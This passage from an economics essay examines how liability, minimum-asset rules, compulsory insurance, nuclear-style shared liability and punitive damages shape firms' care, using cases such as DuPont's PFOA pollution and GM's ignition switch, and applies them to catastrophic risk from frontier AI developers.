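A government can respond by making the parent company pay. Shavell (1986) argues that this reduces risk to the extent that the parent has assets at stake and can control what the subsidiary does. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a change in American law in the opposite direction. Some regional appeals courts had been readier than others to make parents pay for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court overturned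 their approach, which gave some parents stronger protection from those costs. Akey and Appel could therefore compare subsidiaries in regions where the law changed with subsidiaries elsewhere.

Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at the subsidiaries whose parents gained protection. These subsidiaries invested less in reducing pollution, and Akey and Appel found no evidence that they produced more or that work had moved between plants. The increase came mainly from less solvent subsidiaries, as the theory predicts. The effect is much smaller than the changes in Texas, but it came from a single ruling about who pays for clean-ups.

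Two rulings in the Apex Oil case, by a federal district court in 2008 and an appeals court in 2009, had the reverse effect. They made it harder for companies to shed certain clean-up duties in bankruptcy, which left less money for their lenders. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) finds that lenders then charged the affected companies more, and that companies close to bankruptcy released less of the pollutants concerned. *Environmental Liabilities, Borrowing Costs, and Pollution Prevention Activities* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) finds effects across the country, including outside the region where the appeals court's rulings are binding. Unlike a plant's neighbours, lenders can demand changes before they lend.

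Even if the law makes parent companies pay for harm their subsidiaries cause, a large firm can still move a hazard elsewhere by selling the hazardous business or hiring an independent company to do the work. In 1990, the economists Ringleb and Wiggins drew attention to hazardous work moving into small firms, which have few assets for victims to claim.

Old oil wells seem to follow this pattern. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) followed hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. About 8% changed operators in a typical year. Wells with little revenue left were the most likely to be sold, and they tended to go to smaller companies. Five years after a sale, wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than similar idle wells that had kept the same operator.

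Some of these sales may have been made for reasons other than avoiding plugging, since a small company with low overheads may be able to run an old well at a profit when a large one can't. Wells sold to small firms were more likely to keep producing, but this doesn't explain why idle wells went unplugged. Some production may also serve only to put off the cost of plugging. Insurance Journal quotes a complaint from the Texas non-profit Commission Shift that companies can produce "a teaspoon of crude" indefinitely for this purpose. The study compares wells that companies chose to sell with wells they chose to keep, so some of the difference may come from the wells rather than the sales.

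### Minimum assets

A government can also ban firms from a dangerous activity unless they own enough to pay for an accident. Unlike a bond, this doesn't tie up the firm's money, but it excludes some firms that should be allowed to operate. If only firms worth at least $1 billion could run the chemical plant, the rule would force out the careless $300 million firm, but also a $900 million firm that would have been careful anyway.

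Shavell shows in the 2005 article that the best minimum is always lower than the full harm. If the minimum equals the harm and the government lowers it slightly, the firms this lets in can pay for nearly all the damage they might do, so their incentives are almost right. The benefit from those that should operate outweighs the slight additional harm from those that shouldn't. In his model, a minimum is worth having only if the average gain from the activity is less than the expected harm when firms take no care, which for the chemical plant would be $20 million a year.

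A minimum-asset rule only limits which firms may operate. A firm worth $800 million that meets a $700 million minimum has no more reason to be careful than it had before the rule. Firms can also move assets out of victims' reach, so a government would have to keep checking their accounts.

### When no firm is rich enough

These remedies can work for a $1 billion explosion because someone can pay $1 billion. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and warns that someone might use an AI system to release a worse virus. No AI developer, parent company or lender could pay for that. Requiring developers to have $16 trillion in assets, or to post a bond of that size, would amount to a ban. Compulsory insurance would be limited by what insurers can pay, and Friedman's proposal to make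 rival developers cover the shortfall is limited by what the whole industry is worth.

Liability would still have some effect on a very rich developer. A firm that cares only about money buys a precaution if it costs less than the reduction in risk multiplied by the firm's assets. To serve society's interests, it would have to multiply by the full harm instead. Suppose a developer worth $900 billion could reduce the chance of a $16 trillion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. The reduction is worth $16 billion to society but only $900 million to the developer, which would therefore buy the precaution for $500 million but not for $2 billion. Limited assets are less of a problem if the most important precautions are cheap, but a serious problem if safety requires a developer to give up a profitable product.

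Two of the remedies in Shavell's 1986 article don't depend on the firm's wealth. One is criminal punishment, since an executive may fear prison even if the company can't pay. Shavell notes that such punishment is costly for society to impose. The other is direct regulation, which can make a firm take precautions before it is allowed to operate, even if it has no assets. But a regulator has to know which precautions to demand. And a firm that follows the rules doesn't pay for the risk that remains, so it may continue an activity that does more harm than good.

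## Can insurers and rival firms do the inspecting?

Insurers checked Texas drillers before guaranteeing their bonds because they would have to pay for any wells the drillers left unplugged. Liability can therefore lead insurers to inspect firms without the state appointing inspectors.

Suppose the law requires the owner with $300 million to carry insurance for the full $1 billion in order to run the chemical plant. If the premium equals the expected harm at each level of care, the owner bears the plant's full cost to society. That cost is lowest with high care, so the owner picks high care, although it would have taken none without insurance.

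This works only if the insurer knows how careful the owner is. If it charges every plant the same premium, the owner saves nothing by taking care and so takes none. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss. To avoid it, the insurer has to inspect the plant, so a company does the inspecting instead of the state, and the owner pays for it through the premium. Inspection is worthwhile at this plant if it costs less than $6 million a year, the difference between the $20 million cost of a careless plant and the $14 million cost of a careful one.

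The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue give many examples of insurers checking on safety in an article for the Cato Institute. Pollution insurers send engineers to examine a landfill's construction and its operator's waste disposal. Product liability insurers review designs, quality controls and warnings. Car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests new models. Insurers can also turn a customer away, or refuse to pay one who lied on the application. Many check an application closely only after the customer makes a claim. This is cheap because most customers never have an accident, and negligence suits can be cheap for the same reason.

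Ben-Shahar and Logue think insurers often have better information than officials and better reasons to use it. An insurer that underestimates a danger loses money, and one that demands pointless precautions loses customers. An insurer can also let a factory pay a higher premium if it finds a precaution too expensive, whereas an official would order the precaution. But an insurer has these incentives only for harm it would have to pay for. If nobody can trace an illness to the factory, the insurer never receives a claim and has no reason to look for the cause.

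*Encouraging Insurers to Regulate* (Logue 2015) finds that insurers do surprisingly little direct inspection, and suggests that liability itself may be one reason. In most US states, an insurer that inspects a plant carelessly may have to compensate people harmed by its mistake, while one that never inspects usually owes them nothing. Some states protect insurers from these suits. This protection might lead to more inspections, but it would also remove a reason to do them well.

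Other scholars doubt that insurers make firms safer at all. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, summarises the objections of sceptics such as Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who point to insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Part of the dispute is about what to compare insured firms with. An insurer that undoes half the carelessness its policy causes helps, but its customers are still less careful than they would be if they had to pay for accidents themselves.

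### Leaking fuel tanks

Some of the best evidence for private inspection comes from petrol stations. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began requiring owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks, which can contaminate drinking water. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that covered every owner for a flat fee, typically $100 per tank a year, and raised most of the money from fuel taxes. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance.

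Private insurers based their premiums on a tank's age and construction. In 2004, one large insurer charged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Over 30 years, a double-walled tank saved more than $5,300 in premiums, in present value, and cost only about $2,600 to $3,000 more than a single-walled one. In 1997, one insurer declined to cover a typical set of bare steel tanks from 1975, while another charged $5,610 a year to insure them.

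Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states before and after Michigan's change.

| State | How owners paid for leaks after 1995 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
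| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal technical standards forced owners to replace or upgrade old tanks. But Michigan's leak rate fell further than Illinois's, by 1.53 leaks per 100 sites. That amounts to more than 3,000 leaks avoided over eight years, which would have cost about $400 million to clean up. Stations closed at almost the same rate in both states, so closures don't explain the difference. Yin and colleagues think it unlikely that Michigan owners hid more leaks to keep their premiums down, because the penalty for not reporting a leak was $11,000 a day and buyers normally test a site before purchase.

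The study is good evidence that insurance priced by risk makes firms safer than insurance with a flat fee. It doesn't show that insured owners are safer than uninsured ones who face lawsuits, because the owners it used for comparison, in Illinois and Indiana, had coverage from state funds that gave them little reason to be careful. Private insurance also didn't replace state inspection, since officials inspected 30% to 40% of tanks a year in both Michigan and Illinois.

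Compulsory insurance can still make the state's job easier. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, point out that it is simpler to confirm that a station has insurance than that it manages its tanks properly. But an insurance certificate doesn't guarantee that the insurer will pay. The EPA (2011) reviewed 25 tank policies from 12 insurers and found that all met the minimum amount of cover, but that three of the insurers stopped covering tanks that were temporarily out of service, which can still leak. Michigan brought back public money through a law signed in December 2014, which created a new state authority to help owners pay for clean-ups (Michigan DEQ, *Message to Owners and Operators of Leaking Underground Storage Tanks*).

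### Why other risks are harder to insure

Fuel tanks suit insurers unusually well. The three states' records cover about 236,000 tanks, which leaked often enough for insurers to learn which kinds were dangerous. Insurers can judge much of the risk from a tank's age and material without a visit, and a leak at one station doesn't cause leaks at others.

An insurer has much less data for judging risk when accidents are rare or the technology is new. It may then refuse to sell cover, or charge everyone a similar premium, which removes the reward for care. It also struggles with correlated losses, which strike many customers at once. An insurer can pay for a fire at one factory with the premiums from all the others, but if one software flaw disables thousands of companies on the same day, the claims may exceed everything it has collected. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026), Logue regards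 injuries from self-driving cars and medical AI as insurable, because they mostly happen independently of one another, but not the market losses of people who take financial advice from AI.

Insurers protect themselves with policy limits, which cap what they pay, but a low limit also weakens their interest in safety. If the chemical plant's policy pays at most $300 million, the owner's total cost, including the premium and care, is the same as when it was uninsured and had only $300 million to lose, so taking no care is again the cheapest choice.

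Competition can discourage insurers from inspecting. An insurer that sends engineers and demands expensive repairs may lose the customer to one that asks only for a two-page form. The cheaper insurer may look like the better business until a large claim arrives.

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, has had most of these problems. Abraham and Schwarcz (2021), in *Courting Disaster*, explain that insurers kept coverage limits artificially low to cope with them, and that competition was making those limits hard to maintain. During the market's first two decades, most insurers neither rewarded customers for good security nor insisted on it. After a wave of ransomware attacks around 2020, in which criminals locked companies' files and demanded payment, many began to require precautions such as two-step logins. So insurers can learn to demand care, but in this case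 they did so after years of paying claims, which is a poor way to learn about an accident that must not happen even once.

### Nuclear power

The American nuclear industry combines compulsory insurance, shared liability and inspection by rival firms. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, sets out who pays for an accident at a large commercial reactor:

1. The operator must have private liability insurance, currently $500 million per site. It buys this from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies that share the risk.
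2. If the damage exceeds that amount, the operators of all the country's large reactors share the excess, whoever was at fault. Each can owe up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a small surcharge, in yearly instalments of no more than about $25 million. This is a retrospective premium, an insurance payment that falls due only after an accident.
3. Liability ends when that money runs out. The two layers together come to about $16 billion. Congress has undertaken to consider further compensation, but the operators owe nothing more.

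The Act makes it easier for victims to claim, because operators must give up most of their legal defences after a serious release of radiation. In return, it protects them from liability above the cap. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has cost several times $16 billion in compensation and clean-up, so the cap could leave victims or taxpayers to bear much of the cost of a bad accident. Operators have never had to pay into the second layer. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted, cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses.

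Several groups inspect the plants. American Nuclear Insurers sends engineers and adjusts premiums based on what they find. The utilities own a second insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to the plants and also inspects them. They also fund the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded after Three Mile Island. About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff from other utilities spends roughly two weeks at each plant and gives it a confidential grade. Chief executives hear how their plants compare with their rivals', and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, also stations inspectors at the plants and can shut them down.

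That last power seems to matter to the private inspectors too. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressured the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

All these inspectors can miss the same problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years while the insurers, INPO and the commission all inspected the plant.

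It is also unclear how much shared liability led utilities to watch each other. Congress introduced the retrospective premium in 1975, but the utilities didn't create INPO until 1979, after an accident had threatened the whole industry's future. The maximum premium was then only $5 million per reactor, so this history is weak evidence about the effect of a larger one.

### Could AI developers police one another?

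Friedman proposes "shared residual liability", which resembles the nuclear scheme. AI developers would have to cover what a rival can't pay after a catastrophe. A formula would set each developer's share according to how risky it was, using measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue.

He expects this to make rivals monitor each other. A developer that might have to pay for a competitor's disaster would want to know how the competitor tests its models. It would also have a reason to share safety tools, which developers now have little reason to give away. Developers might agree on common safety practices and outside audits, or set up a jointly owned insurer, as many large US law firms have done.

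Sharing the bill could also encourage recklessness, since each developer would know that others might pay for its mistakes. Friedman's main answer is to charge the others only after the responsible developer has run out of money. That developer would then lose as much as it does under existing law, and its rivals would pay the rest of the bill, which the public now bears. Unlike the public, rivals understand the technology and may be able to press a careless competitor to change. Friedman would consider charging them earlier if bankruptcy would destroy a developer with valuable safety research, though this would somewhat weaken the incentive to be careful.

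A harder problem is free riding. Suppose there are five developers, and a thorough check of the most dangerous one would cost $40 million and cut the other four's expected bills by $25 million each. The check would save them $100 million, but none would pay for it alone, and each would prefer that someone else did. The four could split the cost at $10 million each, but they would need an organisation to collect the money and gain access to the fifth developer's work. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) does this for nuclear plants. But most of its founders had regional monopolies, so they lost few customers by letting each other inspect their plants. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a visiting team might learn trade secrets worth far more than the expected savings.

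Another risk is that rivals who cooperate will collude. If developers agree to delay a dangerous model, they also delay a competing product, and they could write safety rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive a challenge under antitrust law, which forbids competitors to restrict competition, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. A broad exemption would make it harder to stop companies from using safety as a pretext for such restrictions. The government could approve each agreement separately, but it would need officials who understood the risks, and the plan is partly meant to make up for a shortage of such officials.

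The formula might also do little to reward care. Computing power, model size and revenue mostly measure a developer's size. If the formula used only those, two developers of the same size would owe the same share, even if one spent ten times as much on safety. The formula could reward the safer one only if someone inspected both.

### How insurers treat AI in late 2026

Insurers have so far done little inspecting of frontier AI developers. According to Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, developers at the end of 2025 typically had one kind of policy for professional mistakes, such as faulty code, and another for injuries and property damage. Some cyber policies might also pay if an AI system created a security hole. Few of these policies mentioned AI, but brokers expected them to cover most of the losses seen up to then, such as those from false answers and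 copyright violations.

That cover has since become less dependable. In August 2026 insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risks (Jergler 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). In September the market was divided, and most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims (Rosanes 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). By November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most business customers hadn't checked theirs (Lucas 2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*). *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen 2026) calls for the government to help build a market for AI insurance.

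Excluding AI from a policy doesn't necessarily make a developer less careful, because a rich developer without insurance has to pay for the harm itself and so has more to lose. But an insurer that has excluded AI has no reason to inspect it. A few specialist companies, including Trout's employer, which audits AI agents against its own standard, do inspect AI systems before insuring them. Their policies mainly serve businesses that sell or use AI products, and do little to cover the catastrophes that the largest developers might cause.

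Developers rarely publish how much insurance they carry. Press reports in October 2025 put OpenAI's cover for new AI risks at up to $300 million, though one person familiar with it said the real figure was much lower. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In the IPO filing, Anthropic warned investors that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, and disclosed that some of its promises to compensate others for losses have no upper limit.

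Ordinary insurance policies are little help in a catastrophe. Trout thinks they almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Even a company that combines several of the largest policies available can get at most about $20 billion of cover.

Trout nevertheless thinks insurers could do the most good with catastrophic risks, because overconfident founders racing for customers are especially likely to neglect those risks. He would require developers to have insurance only for catastrophes, preferably from a single specialised insurer that they owned together. That insurer would have no competitors, so it wouldn't lose customers by being strict. He would also stop a developer from insuring itself through a company that it alone owned.

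The $20 billion ceiling would limit how much safety such an insurer demanded. The precaution that cut the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point was worth $900 million to a $900 billion developer, but it would save the insurer only an expected $20 million. The developer's shareholders would therefore have far more reason to pay for the precaution than the insurer would have to insist on it. The insurer could still be useful if it noticed dangers the developer had overlooked or preferred not to see.

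## What if the danger stays hidden or the bill comes years later?

Even a firm that can afford to pay for all the harm it does may never have to if nobody connects the harm with the firm. Suppose the chemical plant might leak a solvent into the groundwater instead of exploding, which everyone would notice, with the same yearly chances and the same $1 billion of harm. If victims trace only 40% of leaks to the plant, the owner expects to pay an average of $400 million per leak, so it takes no care.

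Multiplying damages by 2.5 would make up for the untraced leaks by raising the bill for each traced one to $2.5 billion. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Under this rule, an owner whose plant blew up in front of the whole town would usually owe only compensation, however badly the managers had behaved. American law instead emphasises how reprehensible the conduct was and how rich the defendant is.

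The multiplier works only if the owner has $2.5 billion to lose. If it has only $1 billion, its effective exposure stays at $400 million. Moderate care would be worth buying only if the owner had at least $1.25 billion of assets, and high care only if it had about $2.2 billion. A firm may therefore have enough assets to make it careful about explosions but not about leaks.

Larger damages also give the owner more reason to hide leaks. Suppose the owner could cut the chance of paying from 40% to 10% by spending $7 million a year to make leaks harder to trace. The table shows the owner's expected yearly cost in millions of dollars.

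| Damages per traced leak | No care | Moderate care | High care | No care, but leaks hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 8 | 9 | 12.8 | 9 |
| $2.5 billion | 20 | 15 | 14 | 12 |

An owner who faces ordinary damages takes no care and doesn't hide leaks. If damages are multiplied, the owner still takes no care, because hiding leaks is cheaper than preventing them, and even fewer victims receive compensation. The multiplier would lead the owner to prevent leaks if hiding them cost more than $9 million a year.

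### Food poisoning

Food poisoning is common and hard to trace. About 48 million Americans a year fall ill from food, 128,000 of them are hospitalized and 3,000 die, according to federal estimates cited in *Food-borne Illnesses and Liability in the U.S.* (Bahalou Horeh, Elbakidze and Sant'Anna, 2021). By the time symptoms start, the victim may have eaten a dozen other meals. For many of the germs involved, health authorities hear of only about 1 case in 38, according to Resources' *Attributing US Foodborne Illness to Food Consumption*, and they often can't tell which food caused the illness.

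According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Food Safety and Product Liability*, fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases of foodborne illness leads to litigation, and fewer still to compensation. Plaintiffs who reach a jury usually lose. *Amber Waves* (2004) reports that they won 31% of 175 jury trials between 1988 and 1997, with a median award of $25,560. *Penalties for Foodborne Illness* covers 511 trials from 1979 to 2014, and reports that plaintiffs won 35% of them, with a median award of $32,264. They were more likely to win if they could name the germ, and less likely if the defendant was rich.

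Many claims end in private settlements rather than trials. Buzby, Frenzen and Rasco (2001), in *Product Liability and Microbial Foodborne Illness*, point out that nobody knows how many people seek compensation. A court can't calculate the multiplier without knowing the chance that a firm will pay. If the chance really were 1 in 10,000, damages for an illness that cost someone $500 would have to be $5 million, and it is hard to imagine a court awarding that much. A single multiplier would also be wrong for most firms, because a restaurant that makes 80 wedding guests ill on the same night is much easier to identify than a factory whose ham makes 80 people ill in 30 states.

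There is little evidence that punitive damages make food safer. Bahalou Horeh and her co-authors compared American states from 1998 to 2018 and found more reported outbreaks and illnesses in those that combined strict liability with punitive damages. They suggest this is because people in those states are more willing to report an illness. They found no significant effect on hospital admissions or deaths, but their data contain an average of only 0.13 admissions per state per year, fewer than the number of deaths, so the result for admissions is weak evidence. An earlier study by Maria Loureiro, using data from 1990 to 2000, found fewer reported illnesses where punitive damages were available.

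### Bills that arrive late

A firm that is certain to pay may still take too little care if it pays late, because it can invest the money in the meantime. At a return of 10% a year, a firm needs to set aside only about $386 million today to pay a $1 billion bill in ten years. For the owner of the chemical plant facing that bill, high care is no longer the cheapest choice if the delay is longer than about 17 months. If the delay is longer than a little over seven years, the owner takes no care at all.

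Some delay is not a problem, because the harm also comes late. If a chemical causes cancer 20 years after exposure, there is a case for giving that harm less weight today. But the incentive to take care weakens when the firm pays years after the harm has happened. Courts can correct this by adding interest. At 10% a year, compounded, the $1 billion bill grows to about $2.6 billion after ten years, which at the same rate is worth $1 billion at the start. But most American courts award simple interest, if they award any. The bill would then be $2 billion, worth only $771 million at the start, so the owner would choose moderate care.

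Interest doesn't help if the managers who make the decision expect to leave before the company has to pay. A plant manager who earns a bonus on this year's profit and plans to retire in five years has little financial reason to worry about a lawsuit in ten. Paying managers in shares helps if investors know about the danger, because the share price then falls at once, but it doesn't help if investors haven't heard of it. Punitive damages may not reach these managers either. Polinsky and Shavell note that when a company pays them, the cost often falls on its shareholders and customers rather than on the employees responsible.

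### DuPont and C8

DuPont was one of the largest and most respected companies in the United States, with plenty of money to pay for harm. From 1951 to 2013 it used PFOA, a chemical also called C8, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of the chemical into the air, the Ohio River and unmarked landfills. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used thousands of internal documents disclosed in lawsuits to reconstruct what the company knew and whether polluting paid.

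By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s, the company knew that PFOA didn't break down in nature and built up in the human body. In 1981 the supplier, 3M, told DuPont of a study in which the fetuses of exposed rats had developed eye defects. DuPont then monitored seven pregnant employees who had worked with the chemical, and two of the babies were born with defects of the eyes and nostrils. The company moved women out of the unit but didn't warn the authorities or the neighbours. In 1984 it sent employees to collect tap water in the area without telling anyone why, and the samples contained PFOA.

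That May, the heads of DuPont's business units met to decide whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it but incinerate the waste, or carry on as before. The executives understood that the company's medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they chose to carry on as before. DuPont later more than doubled production.

Shapira and Zingales estimated what was at stake, with all later costs and profits converted to their value in 1984.

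| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| DuPont's profits from using PFOA | $760 million to $1.5 billion |
| Harm to the health of nearby residents | $369 million |
| Cost of building and running the incinerator | $18.8 million |
| Legal penalties DuPont paid up to 2017 | about $100 million |

For society, the incinerator would have been worth building even if it had prevented only a tenth of the estimated harm. That estimate covers only 70,000 people and six diseases, and leaves out all damage to the environment.

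The incinerator was a much less obvious purchase for DuPont. The company paid about $1.1 billion, including about $470 million around 2005 for a class action, health studies and a federal penalty, and $670 million in 2017 to settle about 3,500 personal claims. But safe investments earned 9.8% a year in 1984, and at that rate these payments were worth only about $100 million at the time of the meeting. Ignoring any damage to its reputation, DuPont would save money by building the incinerator only if its chance of having to pay was above 19%. Penalties after 2017 hardly change this result, since another $1 billion paid in 2025 would have been worth about $22 million in 1984.

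Shapira and Zingales think the executives probably put the chance of being caught below 19%. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency offered chemical companies reduced penalties if they reported risks they had not disclosed. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined, so companies had evidently been withholding risks without being caught.

DuPont was also unlucky. A farming family whose cattle had died beside a DuPont landfill found an expert lawyer, Robert Bilott, through a family connection. DuPont's own lawyers wrote frank emails, apparently without realising that a court could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people exposed to a poison sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Bilott's team used settlement money to pay residents $400 each to give blood and answer questions, and the resulting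 study of about 65,000 people linked PFOA to disease. If each of these four events had an independent 50% chance, all four would happen about 6% of the time.

That figure is only an illustration. Almost any successful lawsuit looks in hindsight like a series of lucky accidents, and the victims might have won another way. The documents also don't show that the executives made this calculation. The memo of the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that long-term exposure to low levels of PFOA was not a health hazard, so some executives may have believed it. But even an executive who foresaw every later payment could have concluded that the incinerator would lose money.

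Earlier or larger penalties could have changed that. If DuPont had paid everything ten years sooner, the penalties would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and the incinerator would have paid for itself if the chance of having to pay was above 7.4%. If DuPont had paid 20 years sooner, a 3% chance would have been enough. At a 6% chance, DuPont would have needed to expect penalties about three times as large, or the same penalties about 12 years earlier, to justify the incinerator. Neither change would have given it a financial reason to stop using PFOA altogether, because the profits were so high.

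About half of the delay came before anyone outside the industry understood the danger. Shapira and Zingales would shorten that part by rewarding employees who report pollution, as federal law already does for people who expose fraud against the government. A 3M employee reported concerns to regulators. 3M then announced that it would stop making the chemical, and the announcement helped Bilott work out what had killed the cattle. Nobody at DuPont reported concerns to regulators. DuPont was the biggest employer in the area, and an employee who spoke up would have struggled to find another job nearby. The rest of the delay came after the first lawsuits, and compound interest at the company's own borrowing rate would have made that part less profitable.

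By 2003, when the press began to pay serious attention, most of the people who made the decision were gone. Of DuPont's 29 directors in 1984, 19 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales searched the press coverage for the executives named in the documents and found mention of only the chief medical officer, whose department the business executives had overruled.

Regulators did poorly in the DuPont case too. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let companies keep using existing chemicals unless the EPA had evidence of a substantial risk, and the EPA relied on the companies for that evidence. When the farmers complained, local regulators told them they weren't looking after their cattle properly. A team appointed jointly by DuPont and the state later raised the acceptable level of PFOA from 1 part per billion to 150. The state official who signed an agreement with DuPont on the pollution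 went on to work for the consultancy that DuPont hired to carry out the agreement. West Virginia's residents had no regulator that relied on its own tests of the water, which might have done better.

### When it pays not to know

In 1991 DuPont's scientists asked for money to study PFOA further. The executives turned them down and decided to "do the study after we are sued". A company lawyer also ran workshops on what employees should avoid writing down.

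Liability can make it profitable for a firm not to find out whether its product is dangerous. Suppose a product has a 10% chance of having a hidden defect that would do $500 million of harm. A $2 million test would reveal the defect, and a $30 million redesign would then prevent four-fifths of the harm. Testing would reduce society's expected loss from $50 million to $15 million, including the cost of the test and any redesign, so the firm ought to test.

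Suppose the firm is strictly liable, but victims of an untested product can prove what hurt them only 20% of the time. The firm then expects to pay $10 million if it doesn't test. If victims' chance of proof stayed at 20% after testing, the firm would test, because its total expected cost would fall to $7 million. But the test report would give victims the evidence they lack. If that evidence lets all of them win, the firm's total expected cost with testing is $15 million, so it doesn't test.

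The problem arises because the firm might avoid paying for the harm. If it always had to pay in full, it would expect to lose $50 million without the test, so it would spend the $2 million to run it. Liability therefore encourages testing for dangers that would come to light anyway, but may discourage testing for dangers that only a test would reveal.

In 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling about 2.6 million cars because the ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was being driven, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. Some GM engineers had known for about a decade that the switch was weak. GM's compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. Anton Valukas, a lawyer whom GM's board hired to investigate, reported that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any.

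Fear of lawsuits was only part of the explanation. GM's engineers had treated the stalling engines as an inconvenience rather than a danger, and in 2007 the federal car safety agency decided not to open an investigation. A lawsuit helped expose the problem when an engineer working for the family of a woman who died in a 2010 crash compared her car's switch with a newer one and found that GM had changed the switch without changing its part number.

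### Why this worries people about AI

Ramakrishnan argues that liability can discourage testing, and that this is especially harmful in AI. Society relies heavily on developers to discover what their models might do, because the risks are new and poorly understood. A developer that investigates a danger creates documents that may help victims prove that its model hurt them. The documents may also show that the developer knew of the risk, which exposes it to punitive damages. Bad publicity would discourage testing even without lawsuits, but lawsuits discourage it further.

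In many other industries, regulators counter this pressure because they can order companies to test products and report hazards. Ramakrishnan slightly overstates the contrast when he says AI has no such regime, since he also notes that California and New York now require frontier AI developers to adopt safety protocols against catastrophic harm. The legal power to demand information also helps little if regulators don't know what to ask for. DuPont kept quiet about PFOA for decades under the Toxic Substances Control Act, one of his examples of a law that encourages testing.

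Ramakrishnan doesn't think strict liability would solve the problem. Victims would no longer have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to show that a particular model caused their injury. Suppose a developer can either offer a model through its own servers, which record how people use it, or release it for anyone to download. If a criminal uses the downloaded version to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital may never be able to prove which model was involved. The developer therefore has a legal reason to choose the riskier release. Under negligence, it would at least have to worry that a jury would find the release careless, but strict liability makes carelessness matter less, and the missing evidence protects the developer just as well.

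### Can the law reward a firm for looking?

One reply is that testing helps a firm defend itself. Under a negligence rule, the maker of the hypothetical product could test it, redesign it if necessary and owe nothing for the remaining harm. Its expected cost would be $5 million, compared with $10 million if it didn't test. Even if every victim could use the test report to prove what caused the injury, the firm would still test as long as courts excused careful firms more than half the time.

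Ignorance is also a poor defence if the missing precaution was cheap. In 1932, a court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio, although few tugs carried one. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to argue that an AI developer can't excuse itself because its rivals are equally careless. It also argues that good safety records reduce a responsible developer's liability, and cites research on the nuclear industry that drew on judges, lawyers and insurers.

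The defence is less useful when a test might reveal a problem that is expensive to fix. If the redesign cost $90 million instead of $30 million, testing would cost the firm $11 million even if courts never made mistakes. The firm would skip the test, although testing would cut society's expected cost from $50 million to $21 million. An AI developer might be in this position if a test could force it to delay its most profitable model.

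Both sides can also use the same record. Adam Raine, a teenager, killed himself after talking to ChatGPT, and his family sued OpenAI. The company replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and had published the results. The family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. If a jury believes the family, the company's testing plans will have helped to show what it skipped.

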